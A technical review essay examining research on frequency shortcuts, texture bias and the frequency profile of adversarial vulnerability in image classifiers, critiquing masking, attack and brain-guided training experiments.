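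The one class above 0.9 for ResNet-18 is "window screen". The network recognised 66% of the complete pictures and 94% of the filtered ones. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio suggest that the network relies so heavily on the dominant frequencies that it has failed to learn other features of the class. But a mask with few frequencies tends to cover a picture with regular ripples, and a window screen is a regular grid, so the filter itself may be making the pictures look like window screens.

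### Shortcut classes on new images

To see how shortcuts affect generalisation, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio compared the average accuracy of shortcut and non-shortcut classes at each threshold, on complete images. Shortcut classes generally did better on the ordinary ImageNet test images and on ImageNet-v2, a newer set collected in the same way. They also did better on ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. The two groups were close on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings. Shortcut classes did worse on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 of the classes. Two further searches gave the same general pattern.

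Their explanation is that most of the shortcuts correspond to textures. New photographs and corrupted ones largely preserve texture, while renditions change or remove it.

Shortcuts are not needed to explain why the shortcut classes score better on ImageNet-v2 and ImageNet-C. A class joins this group if the network still recognises it after a mask removes 95% of the spectrum, which is itself a severe corruption. Such classes are probably easy, and the network was already more accurate on them in the ordinary test images. The comparison between networks has the same problem. CCT and ResNet-50 have nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet (80.57% and 80.1%), but CCT has more shortcut classes and scores higher on ImageNet-C (57.73% against 48.85%). CCT may simply be better at recognising damaged images, whether the damage comes from a mask or from fog.

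The result on renditions is more informative, because the classes that were easier in photographs became the harder ones. If they were simply easier in general, they should have stayed easier. Recognition of these classes therefore seems to depend partly on features that paintings and toys lack. The evidence is stronger at low thresholds, where the groups are large. If ResNet-18's 22 classes above 0.5 are spread evenly across ImageNet, only four or five of them are among the 200 classes of ImageNet-R.

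### Shortcuts and texture

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio go further and call frequency shortcuts an explicit cause of the texture bias of ImageNet networks. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that these networks have a general texture bias. They object to tests that combine one object's shape with another's texture, partly because the texture also fills the background and so takes up more of the picture. They instead suppressed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

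Their images came from 16 broad categories, with 50 pictures in each. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away fine texture but preserved strong edges. When they cut the pictures into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the shapes of object parts, the same network kept 28%. People kept 76% after the same shuffling, and a ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62%.

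The 80% figure probably understates the use of texture, because Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that shortcuts make ImageNet networks depend on texture in general. It is compatible with the networks depending heavily on texture for only a few classes, such as those with regular surface patterns, which fits the counts above better.

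A shortcut can also keep a network from learning texture. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks where fine patterns carry most of the information, including microscope images of tissue, samples of cloth, and photographs of ground surfaces. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and deleted whole diagonals of coefficients from low to high frequency. They chose diagonals as a compromise between broad bands, which reveal little, and single coefficients, which they thought would take too much computation to test.

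They define a low-frequency shortcut by two conditions. The network must rely mostly on a few low frequencies, and a new network must be more accurate when trained and tested on images without those frequencies. The two earlier papers lack the second condition, which directly tests whether relying on a set of frequencies does harm.

Removing low frequencies raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10%. On the tissue images, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.88. Under mild fog, which mainly disturbs low frequencies, the gain was up to 40%. For CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, accuracy rose by only 0.6%. Şirin and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of objects in four kinds of surroundings and tested them on another kind. Removing low frequencies improved accuracy by 8% in one of these tests and 4% in another.

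They attribute the shortcuts to background features such as shading and camera effects. Their measure of reliance probably exaggerates the role of the lowest frequency, which is the image's mean brightness. Removing it only from the test images lowered accuracy by up to 28%, but this also distorts an image severely, which is why Abello and colleagues never deleted it. The retraining results avoid this problem because the training and test images match. Part of the gain may come from evening out the brightness, but that would still mean the networks had been using brightness in a way that hurt their performance.

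Heavy reliance on low frequencies was not always harmful. The image-text model CLIP relied strongly on these frequencies when classifying ground surfaces, and its accuracy fell sharply when Şirin and colleagues removed them. The researchers had retrained only a final layer on top of CLIP, so the rest of the model could not learn finer features.

### Whether shortcuts protect against attacks

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio also report that shortcut classes, especially those with strong shortcuts, kept higher accuracy than other classes under adversarial attack. They suggest that networks that use frequency shortcuts can be "inherently robust to adversarial noise", because such noise hardly changes textures. They add that CCT, which had the most shortcut classes of the four networks, was also the most robust.

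The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image once:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\mathcal L(\Phi(x),y)\bigr).$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss. The attack calculates these directions once, at the original image, and moves every pixel by the full amount ε, here 4 of 255 brightness levels. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and recalculates the directions after each one, so it can adjust when they change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, describes iterative attacks as strictly more powerful than single-step ones.

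The difference is large for networks with ordinary training. In *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022), an 11-layer VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 had 17.59% accuracy under the single-step attack and 3.36% under projected gradient descent at the same strength. The difference is smaller for adversarially trained networks. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 44.5% accuracy under the single-step attack at ε = 4/255, 38.7% under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, and 34.1% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all networks without robust training to below 10% accuracy.

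These averages make it unlikely that ordinary ImageNet networks are robust in hundreds of their classes. A handful of classes with strong shortcuts could still be robust, since 22 classes out of 1,000 hardly affect an average. Checking this would require a stronger attack with results for each class.

Even under the single-step attack, the comparison does not isolate the effect of shortcuts, because shortcut classes were also easier on clean images. If the attack overturned half of the correct answers in every class, a class with 90% clean accuracy would end at 45% and one with 70% at 35%, although the attack was equally effective on both. Classes also differ in robustness for other reasons. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found such differences even with balanced training data, and *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found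 gaps of up to 80% between ImageNet classes after adversarial training.

A fairer test would pair each shortcut class with a non-shortcut class of equal clean accuracy and attack both with projected gradient descent. If accuracy still fell less on the shortcut classes, that would be good evidence for the claim.

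## What masks show about adversarial vulnerability

Ordinary networks use fine detail that people barely see, and adversarial perturbations are also hard for people to see. Many researchers therefore suspected that attacks work by altering high frequencies, and that a network ignoring high frequencies would resist them.

This hypothesis combines three claims: that perturbations have most of their power at high frequencies, that robust networks rely on lower frequencies than ordinary ones, and that making a network rely on lower frequencies makes it robust. Only the third implies a defence, and it can be false even if the other two are true. A network may have weaknesses at every frequency, so an attacker who can no longer exploit the high ones can exploit the low ones instead.

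### The spectrum of a perturbation

A perturbation is the difference between the adversarial image and the original, δ = x′ − x, so researchers can transform it like any other image. With u and v counted from the centre of the array, the share of its power up to frequency f is

$$P(f)=\frac{\sum_{\sqrt{u^2+v^2}\le f}|\mathcal F\delta(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{u,v}|\mathcal F\delta(u,v)|^2}.$$

*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) summarises this curve by its half-power frequency, where P(f) reaches 0.5. This is given as a fraction of the sampling frequency, which is 32 cycles per image for a 32-pixel image.

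A perturbation with equal power at every coefficient would have a half-power frequency of 0.40, because most coefficients lie far from the centre. An attack therefore leans towards high frequencies only if its value is above 0.40. Perturbations against an ordinary ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues tested on greyscale CIFAR-10 images had a value of 0.442, so they leaned slightly towards high frequencies. Those against an ordinary VGG19 on Tiny ImageNet had a value of 0.316, so they leaned towards low frequencies.

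The spectrum shows where an unrestricted attack puts its power. To find out what an attacker could do with other frequencies, researchers restrict the attack with a mask. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) used the discrete cosine transform D, which has only real coefficients. At each step of projected gradient descent, they computed the gradient of the loss and kept the chosen frequencies:

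$$g_M=D^{-1}\bigl(M\odot D(\nabla_x\mathcal L)\bigr).$$

The attack then moves the image along $g_M$. If the limit applies to the perturbation's overall norm, the step is proportional to $g_M$ and stays within the mask. If the limit applies to each pixel, the step is proportional to sign($g_M$), and taking the sign creates new frequencies. A pure wave becomes a square wave, which has about 81% of its power at the original frequency and the rest at higher odd multiples of it. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this effect. It occurs in most of their experiments, so their "low-frequency" attacks also contain some higher frequencies.

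### Different datasets, different weak frequencies

Maiya and colleagues measured how strongly each frequency of a perturbation affected the highest class score of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the effect was strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved it towards low ones. In Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet networks, it was already strongest at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated it further.

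Attacks restricted to a single frequency showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks were most vulnerable to high-frequency attacks, and adversarially trained ones to low-frequency attacks. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training made networks more robust at all frequencies but did not reverse the trend across frequencies. The differences between datasets also appeared with VGG16. They remained when the photographs were shrunk, so image size alone does not explain them.

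Maiya and colleagues conclude that researchers had generalised from CIFAR-10. They also object to using blur as evidence that attacks are high-frequency. If blurring an image defeats an attack, the natural comparison is to remove the low frequencies instead. But this also removes much of what identifies the object, so nobody can tell whether a change in accuracy comes from removing part of the attack or from removing information about the object.

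*Hold me tight!* measures the same thing as a distance. In this paper, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) define the margin of an image x in a set of frequencies S as the size of the smallest perturbation, made only of those frequencies, that changes the label:

$$\text{margin}_S(x)=\min_{\delta\in S}\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{such that}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x),$$

where F(x) is the network's label for x. A small margin means that an attacker needs little power in those frequencies. To estimate it, they used a version of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and moved a small block of cosine frequencies from low to high.

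On ImageNet and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, so high-frequency perturbations had to be larger to change the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even across frequencies.

The difference could come from the networks rather than the images, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks on them. For MNIST and ImageNet the margins largely swapped too, though not exactly. The networks' design had not changed, so the data must determine much of where the weak frequencies lie. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep only a 16-by-16 block of low cosine frequencies. These networks had large margins at high frequencies, and so did a network trained on unfiltered images after a few more epochs on the filtered ones. Networks evidently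 become sensitive to high frequencies when these help to predict the labels, and lose that sensitivity when they no longer help.

Frequency is a useful description only if the features a network uses line up with frequency bands. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show this with artificial 100-dimensional data in which a single direction separates two classes. The median margin was 2.5 along that direction and 102 in three dimensions at right angles to it, but 27.9 in three dimensions chosen at random. The random dimensions included a little of the separating direction, which hid most of the contrast. A frequency band can mix features in the same way, so similar margins across bands do not prove that a network uses every part of every band.

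### Small kernels as a cause

Networks of different designs are vulnerable at different frequencies on the same images, so the data alone cannot explain which frequencies a network is vulnerable to. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) attributes this bias to the small kernels of convolutional networks. A pattern confined to a few pixels spreads across many frequencies, and a kernel one pixel wide responds equally to all of them. This makes it hard for a network built from small kernels to use low frequencies while ignoring high ones.

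The principle shows only that a small kernel must respond to a broad range of frequencies, not that it must favour high ones. A kernel with three equal weights, for instance, mostly passes low frequencies. The case for a high-frequency bias therefore depends on experiments.

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10: convolutional networks with small kernels, convolutional networks with kernels as wide as the image, fully connected networks, and locally connected networks, which have small kernels but learn separate weights for each position. Only the convolutional networks with small kernels had adversarial perturbations with much power at high frequencies, and that power increased with depth. Small kernels alone were not enough to produce this effect, since the locally connected networks also had them.

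They also added a faint low-, middle- or high-frequency signal for each class to the training and test images, and checked which linear networks could use it. The table gives test accuracies for the deeper versions. Without the signal, linear networks reached about 41%.

| Network | Low-frequency signal | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared kernels | 100% | 94.17% | 98.47% |
| Image-wide kernels | 100% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
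| Locally connected | 100% | 47.36% | 54.73% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.37% | 41.21% |

All four networks could use the low-frequency signal, but only the one with small shared kernels made good use of the other signals. This supports the claim that small kernels make high-frequency signals easier to learn. The effect on perturbations also depends on the dataset, since it appeared on CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, which has little useful information at high frequencies.

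Adversarial perturbations for vision transformers had more power at low frequencies than those for a ResNet-18 that Ortega Caro and colleagues had stopped training at a similar accuracy of about 80%. But avoiding small kernels, by using larger ones or transformers, did not make networks much less vulnerable overall. Attacks still worked at other frequencies, which is hard to explain if high frequencies are the main source of vulnerability.

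### Aliasing as a cause

Convolutional networks also shrink their internal arrays from layer to layer, often by keeping every second value. This can turn a high frequency into a low one, an effect called aliasing. For example, keeping every second value of the signal 3, 1, 3, 1 gives 3, 3, a constant signal brighter than the original's average. Starting one position later gives 1, 1. The later layers therefore receive the same values from a rapid wave as they would from a real change in brightness.

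An attacker could exploit this by adding a faint high-frequency pattern that becomes a misleading low-frequency one inside the network. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* describes perturbations built for this purpose that people can't see but that drastically change the network's internal arrays, much as ordinary attacks do. This shows that such an attack is possible, but it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary attack's success depends on aliasing.

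The usual way to avoid aliasing when shrinking an array is to first remove the frequencies that the smaller array cannot represent. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, Ribeiro and Schön (2021) found that an image classifier did not prevent aliasing in its intermediate layers, although it could in principle have learned to do so with its own kernels.

*FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (2022) reports that aliasing increased during catastrophic overfitting, a failure of adversarial training in which a network training against a single-step attack suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. It proposes applying a low-pass mask to the network's feature maps before each downsampling step. According to *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023), this kind of downsampling makes networks more robust to common corruptions and even to adversarial attacks, but the mask's sharp cut-off causes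 other artefacts, known as spectral leakage.

These gains are consistent with aliasing as a cause, but the remedy also deletes high frequencies from the internal arrays, and that deletion could itself improve robustness. A useful comparison would be a network that deletes the same frequencies without shrinking its arrays, so that no aliasing could occur with or without the mask.

### What adversarially trained networks rely on

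Filtered test images show more directly which frequencies robust networks use. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested ResNet-18 networks on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so they added a third network and stopped its training on clean images early to match the adversarially trained network's accuracy. The scores below count only images that the network labelled correctly before filtering.

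| Training | Low-pass mask | High-pass mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8% | 16.5% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 14.5% | 17.6% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial | 71.1% | 3.6% | 73.4% |

The adversarially trained network did not need the high frequencies in most cases, and it could do almost nothing with them alone. The network whose training was stopped early behaved like the ordinary one, so lower clean accuracy does not explain this shift toward low frequencies. The masks that Karantzas and colleagues learned for an adversarially trained network shifted the same way.

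This only appears to contradict Maiya and colleagues, who found that ordinary networks for large photographs were already most vulnerable at low frequencies. An attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label, while a low-pass mask removes all the fine detail at once, so an ordinary network can be easiest to attack at low frequencies and still fail when the image's high frequencies are removed.

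Zhang and Zhu suggest that robustness comes with a better grasp of shapes and contours, but their results show that a network can improve on a test of shape recognition while gaining little protection against strong attacks. They tested the networks on stylised images, whose textures come from paintings. The weakest adversarial training, with ε = 1/255, raised accuracy on these images from 16.83% to 22.07%, but accuracy under an attack of 8/255 was only 1.70%. Training at 8/255 raised accuracy under that attack to 31.16%, but accuracy on stylised images was lower, at 19.75%.

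### Why noise can still do harm over a wider band

Subramanian and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training widened the frequency band in which noise made networks fail. This is compatible with the shift towards low frequencies, because a network that performs well when only low frequencies are kept may still be sensitive to noise at higher ones.

Suppose an ordinary network relies mainly on middle and high frequencies, and adversarial training teaches it to use low ones as well. It will then do better on low-pass images, but low-frequency noise will also do more harm because the network now uses those frequencies. If noise at higher frequencies still affects the network, the range of frequencies at which noise does harm now extends lower.

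The choice of threshold can widen the band further. To reach the 50% accuracy threshold that Subramanian and colleagues use, a network with 90% clean accuracy (accuracy without noise) has to lose 40 percentage points, but one with 60% has to lose only 10. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so noise in a given band can push the network below 50% even if it reduces accuracy by no more points than it did before the training. Measuring the noise that halves each network's clean accuracy would reduce this effect.

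Neither result shows at which frequencies an attack would have most of its power. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the margin most at high frequencies on all three of their datasets, even though the training perturbations on CIFAR-10 had hardly any power there. They explain this with artificial data in which two features could separate the classes. A slight change in the size of one feature made the network switch to using only that feature. Small low-frequency perturbations may similarly push a network into a solution that no longer uses high frequencies.

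### Robust networks and brain data

Li and colleagues looked for a low-frequency preference in networks that had become robust by other means. Some of these networks were trained with recordings from the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images. One, a ResNet-18, was trained to respond similarly to pictures that produced similar activity in a mouse's brain. Another, a VGG19, was trained to predict a monkey's neural responses while also classifying images.

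Both networks became more robust. The perturbation size needed to fool the network in half of cases rose from 1.25 to 2.89 brightness levels with the mouse data, and from 1.84 to 2.46 with the monkey data. The half-power frequency of the perturbations fell from 0.442 to 0.316 for the mouse-trained network, but only from 0.316 to 0.306 for the monkey-trained one.

To test the networks on something other than attacks, Li and colleagues built hybrid images with the low frequencies of one picture and the high frequencies of another:

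$$\mathcal F x_{\text{hybrid}}=M\odot\mathcal F x_{\text{low}}+(1-M)\odot\mathcal F x_{\text{high}}.$$

As the cut-off of the low-pass mask M rises, the hybrid takes more from the first picture, and at some point the network becomes more likely to predict that picture's class than the other's. For 32-pixel images, this switch happened at about 8.4 cycles per image for the ordinary ResNet and 5.9 for the mouse-trained one, so the mouse-trained network needed fewer of the first picture's frequencies before the switch. The switch also happened at a lower cut-off for the monkey-trained network than for the ordinary ResNet, but the difference was smaller.

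The hybrid test avoids a weakness of the single-radius masks in earlier experiments because both halves of the spectrum are present and compete to determine the network's output. It measures which half the network relies on more, but a network that relies more on low frequencies may still be easy to fool with low-frequency perturbations.

The size of the shifts may reflect the animals' eyesight. Neurons in the mouse's visual cortex prefer very coarse patterns, about 2.7 cycles per image for the pictures in the mouse experiment by Li and colleagues' conversion, while the corresponding figure for the monkey is 16.3. But the monkey-trained network became about a third harder to fool with almost no change in the spectrum of its perturbations. Li and colleagues accept that the network probably learned other robust features from the monkey data too.

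They also examined published CIFAR-10 networks, including seven built to resist attacks and two built to resist common corruptions. All nine had lower half-power frequencies than the ordinary networks, and the networks that took larger perturbations to fool tended to have lower ones. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed the same relationship. This is good evidence that robust networks tend to rely more on lower frequencies, at least among the networks tested, but it can't show whether that reliance makes them robust.

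### Forcing networks to use other frequencies

Li and colleagues therefore put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and trained the combination on CIFAR-10. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels halves the amplitude of a wave at 4 cycles per image and leaves about 6% at 8 cycles. The blurred network was more robust than ordinary ones to attacks and common corruptions, but too much blur reduced accuracy on corrupted images again.

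This supports a causal role for frequency, but the blur changes more than which frequencies the network relies on. An attacker's perturbation also passes through the blur, so a wave at 8 cycles has to be 16 times as strong to reach the network with the same amplitude. The attack also calculates its direction from gradients that have passed through the blur, so a gain in measured robustness may partly reflect a harder search for the attacker.

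Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues left the input alone and changed the training objective instead. Their paper, *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), adds two penalties to the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal L(x,y)+\lambda_1\|f(x)-f(x_{\text{low}})\|_2^2+\lambda_2\|f(x)-f(x_{\text{high}})\|_2^2.$$

Here f(x) is the list of class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, and $x_{\text{low}}$ and $x_{\text{high}}$ are filtered copies of x. If λ₂ is zero, the network has to give the complete image almost the same scores as its low-pass copy, which discourages it from relying on fine detail.

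Under projected gradient descent with ε = 0.03, the low-frequency penalty gave networks up to 41% accuracy on photographs of house numbers but no robustness on CIFAR-10. Bernhard and colleagues relate this difference to where the useful information lies, which is mostly at low frequencies in house numbers but across the spectrum in CIFAR-10. An ordinary network trained on house numbers was also not very sensitive to high-frequency noise.

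This is some evidence against the hypothesis. An ordinary network trained on house numbers already relied mostly on low frequencies, so the penalty probably had less to change there. If the shift itself produced robustness, the larger gain should have come on CIFAR-10.

The spectra of the perturbations help to explain the failure. Bernhard and colleagues found that perturbations for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread fairly evenly across frequencies. After training on low-pass images, the network was less sensitive to high-frequency noise, but the attacker could still fool it with perturbations at low frequencies, which it still responded to.

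Bernhard and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made for one network would fool another. Perturbations made for networks that saw only very high frequencies rarely fooled an ordinary network, so an effective attack on the ordinary network had to use more of the spectrum. Perturbations also transferred less well between the ordinary network and low-pass networks as the filter became stricter. From this, Bernhard and colleagues infer that the low-frequency features the two kinds of network share are mostly robust. But poor transfer can also mean that the networks have different weaknesses, and attacks on the low-pass networks show that they had weaknesses of their own.

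Adversarial training allows a more direct test, because researchers can choose the frequencies of the training perturbations. Maiya and colleagues gave low-frequency perturbations a weight of λ and high-frequency ones a weight of 1 − λ. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, more weight on low frequencies made networks more robust but less accurate on clean images, although robustness on ImageNet fell steeply at λ = 0.9, where training nearly left out the middle frequencies. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as λ increased.

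Training against low-frequency perturbations makes a network resist changes at low frequencies. On large photographs, this was the most useful kind of resistance to train, which suggests that much of the vulnerability lay at low frequencies. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness follows, since these frequencies also identify most objects.

### Brain-guided networks and the human channel

Shao, Ren and colleagues investigated whether a frequency preference explains why brain data make networks robust. They began with seven networks, each trained to classify images while matching human brain activity in a different visual area. The areas run from the primary visual cortex to the temporal-occipital area, which responds to whole objects. Training networks to match later areas made them more robust. Four comparison networks were trained with either no brain signals, random signals, or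 brain signals paired with the wrong images.

Shao and colleagues computed the spectra of successful perturbations and divided them into bands, most of them an octave wide. For each of the ten networks other than the unguided one, they compared the change in a band's share of power with the change in robustness. The rank correlations were:

| Band, in cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
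|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The band from 28 to 56 is the human channel, where noise most impairs people's ability to recognise objects. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.98 means the two rankings were nearly identical. The same pattern appeared with other attack strengths and methods.

The correlation is less decisive than it looks because the networks form a series, from early to late brain areas, and anything that changes steadily along the series will correlate with robustness. The spectra also come from only one trained copy of each network. Shao and colleagues provide better evidence with an experiment that changes the frequencies directly.

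They used phase scrambling, which keeps the amplitude of every wave but shifts the waves outside a chosen band to random positions. If φ is a wave's original phase, φᵣ a random one and M the mask's weight at that frequency, the new phase is the angle of

$$M\,e^{i\varphi}+(1-M)\,e^{i\varphi_r}.$$

Where the mask M is 1, the wave at that frequency keeps its position, and where M is 0, its position is random. The image keeps its contrast at every frequency, but the waves outside the chosen band no longer line up to form edges and objects, so a network has to learn from the intact band. Deleting the other frequencies would also change the image's power spectrum, and in a comparison it gave less precise control over which frequencies the networks relied on.

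Shao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes. They scrambled 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one, except in one condition that mixed several masks. They never altered the test images. They trained five networks per condition with different random starting weights, which shows how much of a difference could be due to chance. To measure robustness, they combined accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks at seven strengths, from 1 to 7 brightness levels.

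| Frequencies left intact in the altered images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with the strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, fading out like a 1.5-pixel blur | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, with a mixture of blur widths | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
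| All except the human channel | Lower |
| All except those below 3.5 cycles | Lower by a larger amount |

The two blur-shaped masks overlap with the human channel. For a 224-pixel image, a blur of 1.5 pixels has a weight of 0.5 at 28 cycles per image and 0.06 at 56. Preserving the human channel alone made networks less robust, which counts against the idea that earlier successes with blur came from the part of the channel it preserved.

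Biasing training towards low frequencies brought only modest gains in robustness, too small to explain how robust the brain-guided networks were. It moved perturbation power towards low frequencies much further than brain guidance had, so if that shift were the main cause of robustness, it should have produced at least as large a gain. Even the modest gains are uncertain, because Shao and colleagues report them in their results but write in their methods that every frequency-biased network was comparable to or below the baseline.

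The formula for the human-channel mask raises another doubt. The mask is a bell curve on a scale of log₂ f, where f is in cycles per image. Its printed centre is 4.5, or 22.6 cycles per image, which is below the intended band. Subramanian and colleagues also used 4.5, but they counted octaves from 1.75 cycles per image, which puts their centre at 39.6. If the experiment followed the printed formula, the mask's weight was at least half its maximum only between 16 and 32 cycles per image, and was 0.16 at 39.6.

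The error may be only in the text, since Shao and colleagues report that perturbation power rose in the intended band. If the code has the same error, the negative result applies mostly to a lower band, and the human channel has yet to be properly tested. The finding about low frequencies does not depend on this mask.

### Geometry as an alternative

Shao and colleagues propose that brain guidance works by changing how a network arranges images internally. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. The points for different views of one object form a continuous surface. If the surfaces for different objects are compact and far apart, a small change to an image is less likely to move its point across the boundary into another class.

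A preference for certain frequencies could be a by-product of this arrangement. Features that differ between objects but are stable across views of the same object would help to separate the surfaces, and many of these features may lie at low frequencies or in the human channel. Steering a network to those frequencies limits where it finds features but doesn't determine which ones it learns.

As a check, the networks' internal distances between 1,000 images were compared with the distances in one person's brain activity. Most frequency-biased networks were no more similar to the brain than ordinary ones. The exception was a strong bias with a mixture of blur widths, which slightly increased similarity to two earlier visual areas. Brain-guided networks were much more similar to those areas, as expected given that their training rewarded this similarity.

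This comparison is consistent with the geometric account but does not test its causal claim. Earlier work on the same guided networks gives the account more support, because imposing only coarse features of the brain's arrangement reproduced some of the gain in robustness. Shao and colleagues also note a limit of the frequency experiment. They changed a whole network's preference through its training images, whereas neurons within a single brain area prefer many different frequencies. A network with such a mixture of preferences built into its design might respond differently.

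## When a masking result misleads

The experiments so far assume that each frequency has its own separate effect, that filtered images are a fair test of a network trained on whole ones, and that frequency bands are comparable with each other. Each assumption can fail, although there is at least a partial check for most of these failures.

### Frequencies that act together

Suppose a network can recognise a class from either of two frequencies, A and B. Deleting one at a time makes both look irrelevant:

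| Test | Answer | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | Correct | A is irrelevant |
| Delete B | Correct | B is irrelevant |
| Delete both | Wrong | A or B matters |

Now suppose the network needs both. Keeping one at a time makes both look useless:

| Test | Answer | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only A | Wrong | A tells the network nothing |
| Keep only B | Wrong | B tells the network nothing |
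| Keep both | Correct | A and B together suffice |

A retention test exposes the first case and a deletion test exposes the second, but running both can still miss frequencies that a network uses. If a network needs any two of three frequencies, for example, it still answers correctly when one is deleted and fails when only one is kept. Neither test then identifies any of the three, so single-frequency deletion can overlook a shortcut that relies on them.

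The full check tests every combination, which is possible only for a few bands. A 224-pixel image has about 25,000 separate frequencies, and these form more than 300 million pairs. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024), in *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, divide the spectrum into M bands and filter the images through all 2^M combinations. They then calculate each band's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much a player adds to every possible team. With v for the network's score, the value for two bands is

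$$\psi_A=\tfrac12\bigl[v(A)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(AB)-v(B)\bigr].$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, A gets ½ when either frequency suffices and also ½ when the network needs both. So the Shapley value no longer calls A irrelevant, but it gives the same number to two opposite situations. The quantity

$$v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)$$

separates them. It is −1 when either frequency suffices, +1 when the network needs both, and 0 when their effects simply add up. Anyone who has tested all the combinations can calculate it at no extra cost.

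*Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) groups the frequencies of 224-pixel images into 25 bins before computing Shapley values. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 depended mainly on low frequencies, while an ordinary one was sensitive to higher frequencies, consistent with the other evidence. Even 25 bins have 33.6 million combinations, too many to test one by one. Grouping also hides any joint effects among frequencies in the same bin.

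### Why responses to waves do not add up

Joint effects are common because any non-linear step can create them. In Karantzas and colleagues' example of (cos a + cos b)², a squaring layer produces waves at the sum and difference of its two input frequencies. For inputs of 3 and 5 cycles per image, these are waves of 8 and 2 cycles. They appear only when both inputs are present, so the response to the pair is not the sum of the separate responses. If the next layer responds only to 8 cycles, it responds to the pair but to neither wave alone, because squaring them separately produces waves of 6 and 10 cycles. It would also respond to a single wave of 4 cycles in the image, because squaring doubles its frequency.

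This also affects noise tests. When an experimenter adds a wave to a photograph, the network mixes it with the photograph's own waves, so the wave's effect depends on the photograph. A heat map like Yin and colleagues' averages over these differences.

### Unfamiliar images and lost information

A network trained on ordinary photographs has never seen a strongly filtered one. If its accuracy falls on filtered images, the filter may have removed information the network needs, or the images may be so unlike the training photographs that they mislead it.

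Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered test images differ from its training images. They altered pixels instead of frequencies. Their ResNet-50 labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Missing information therefore explains at most 13 of the 76 lost points, and the other 63 come from the mismatch between training and test images.

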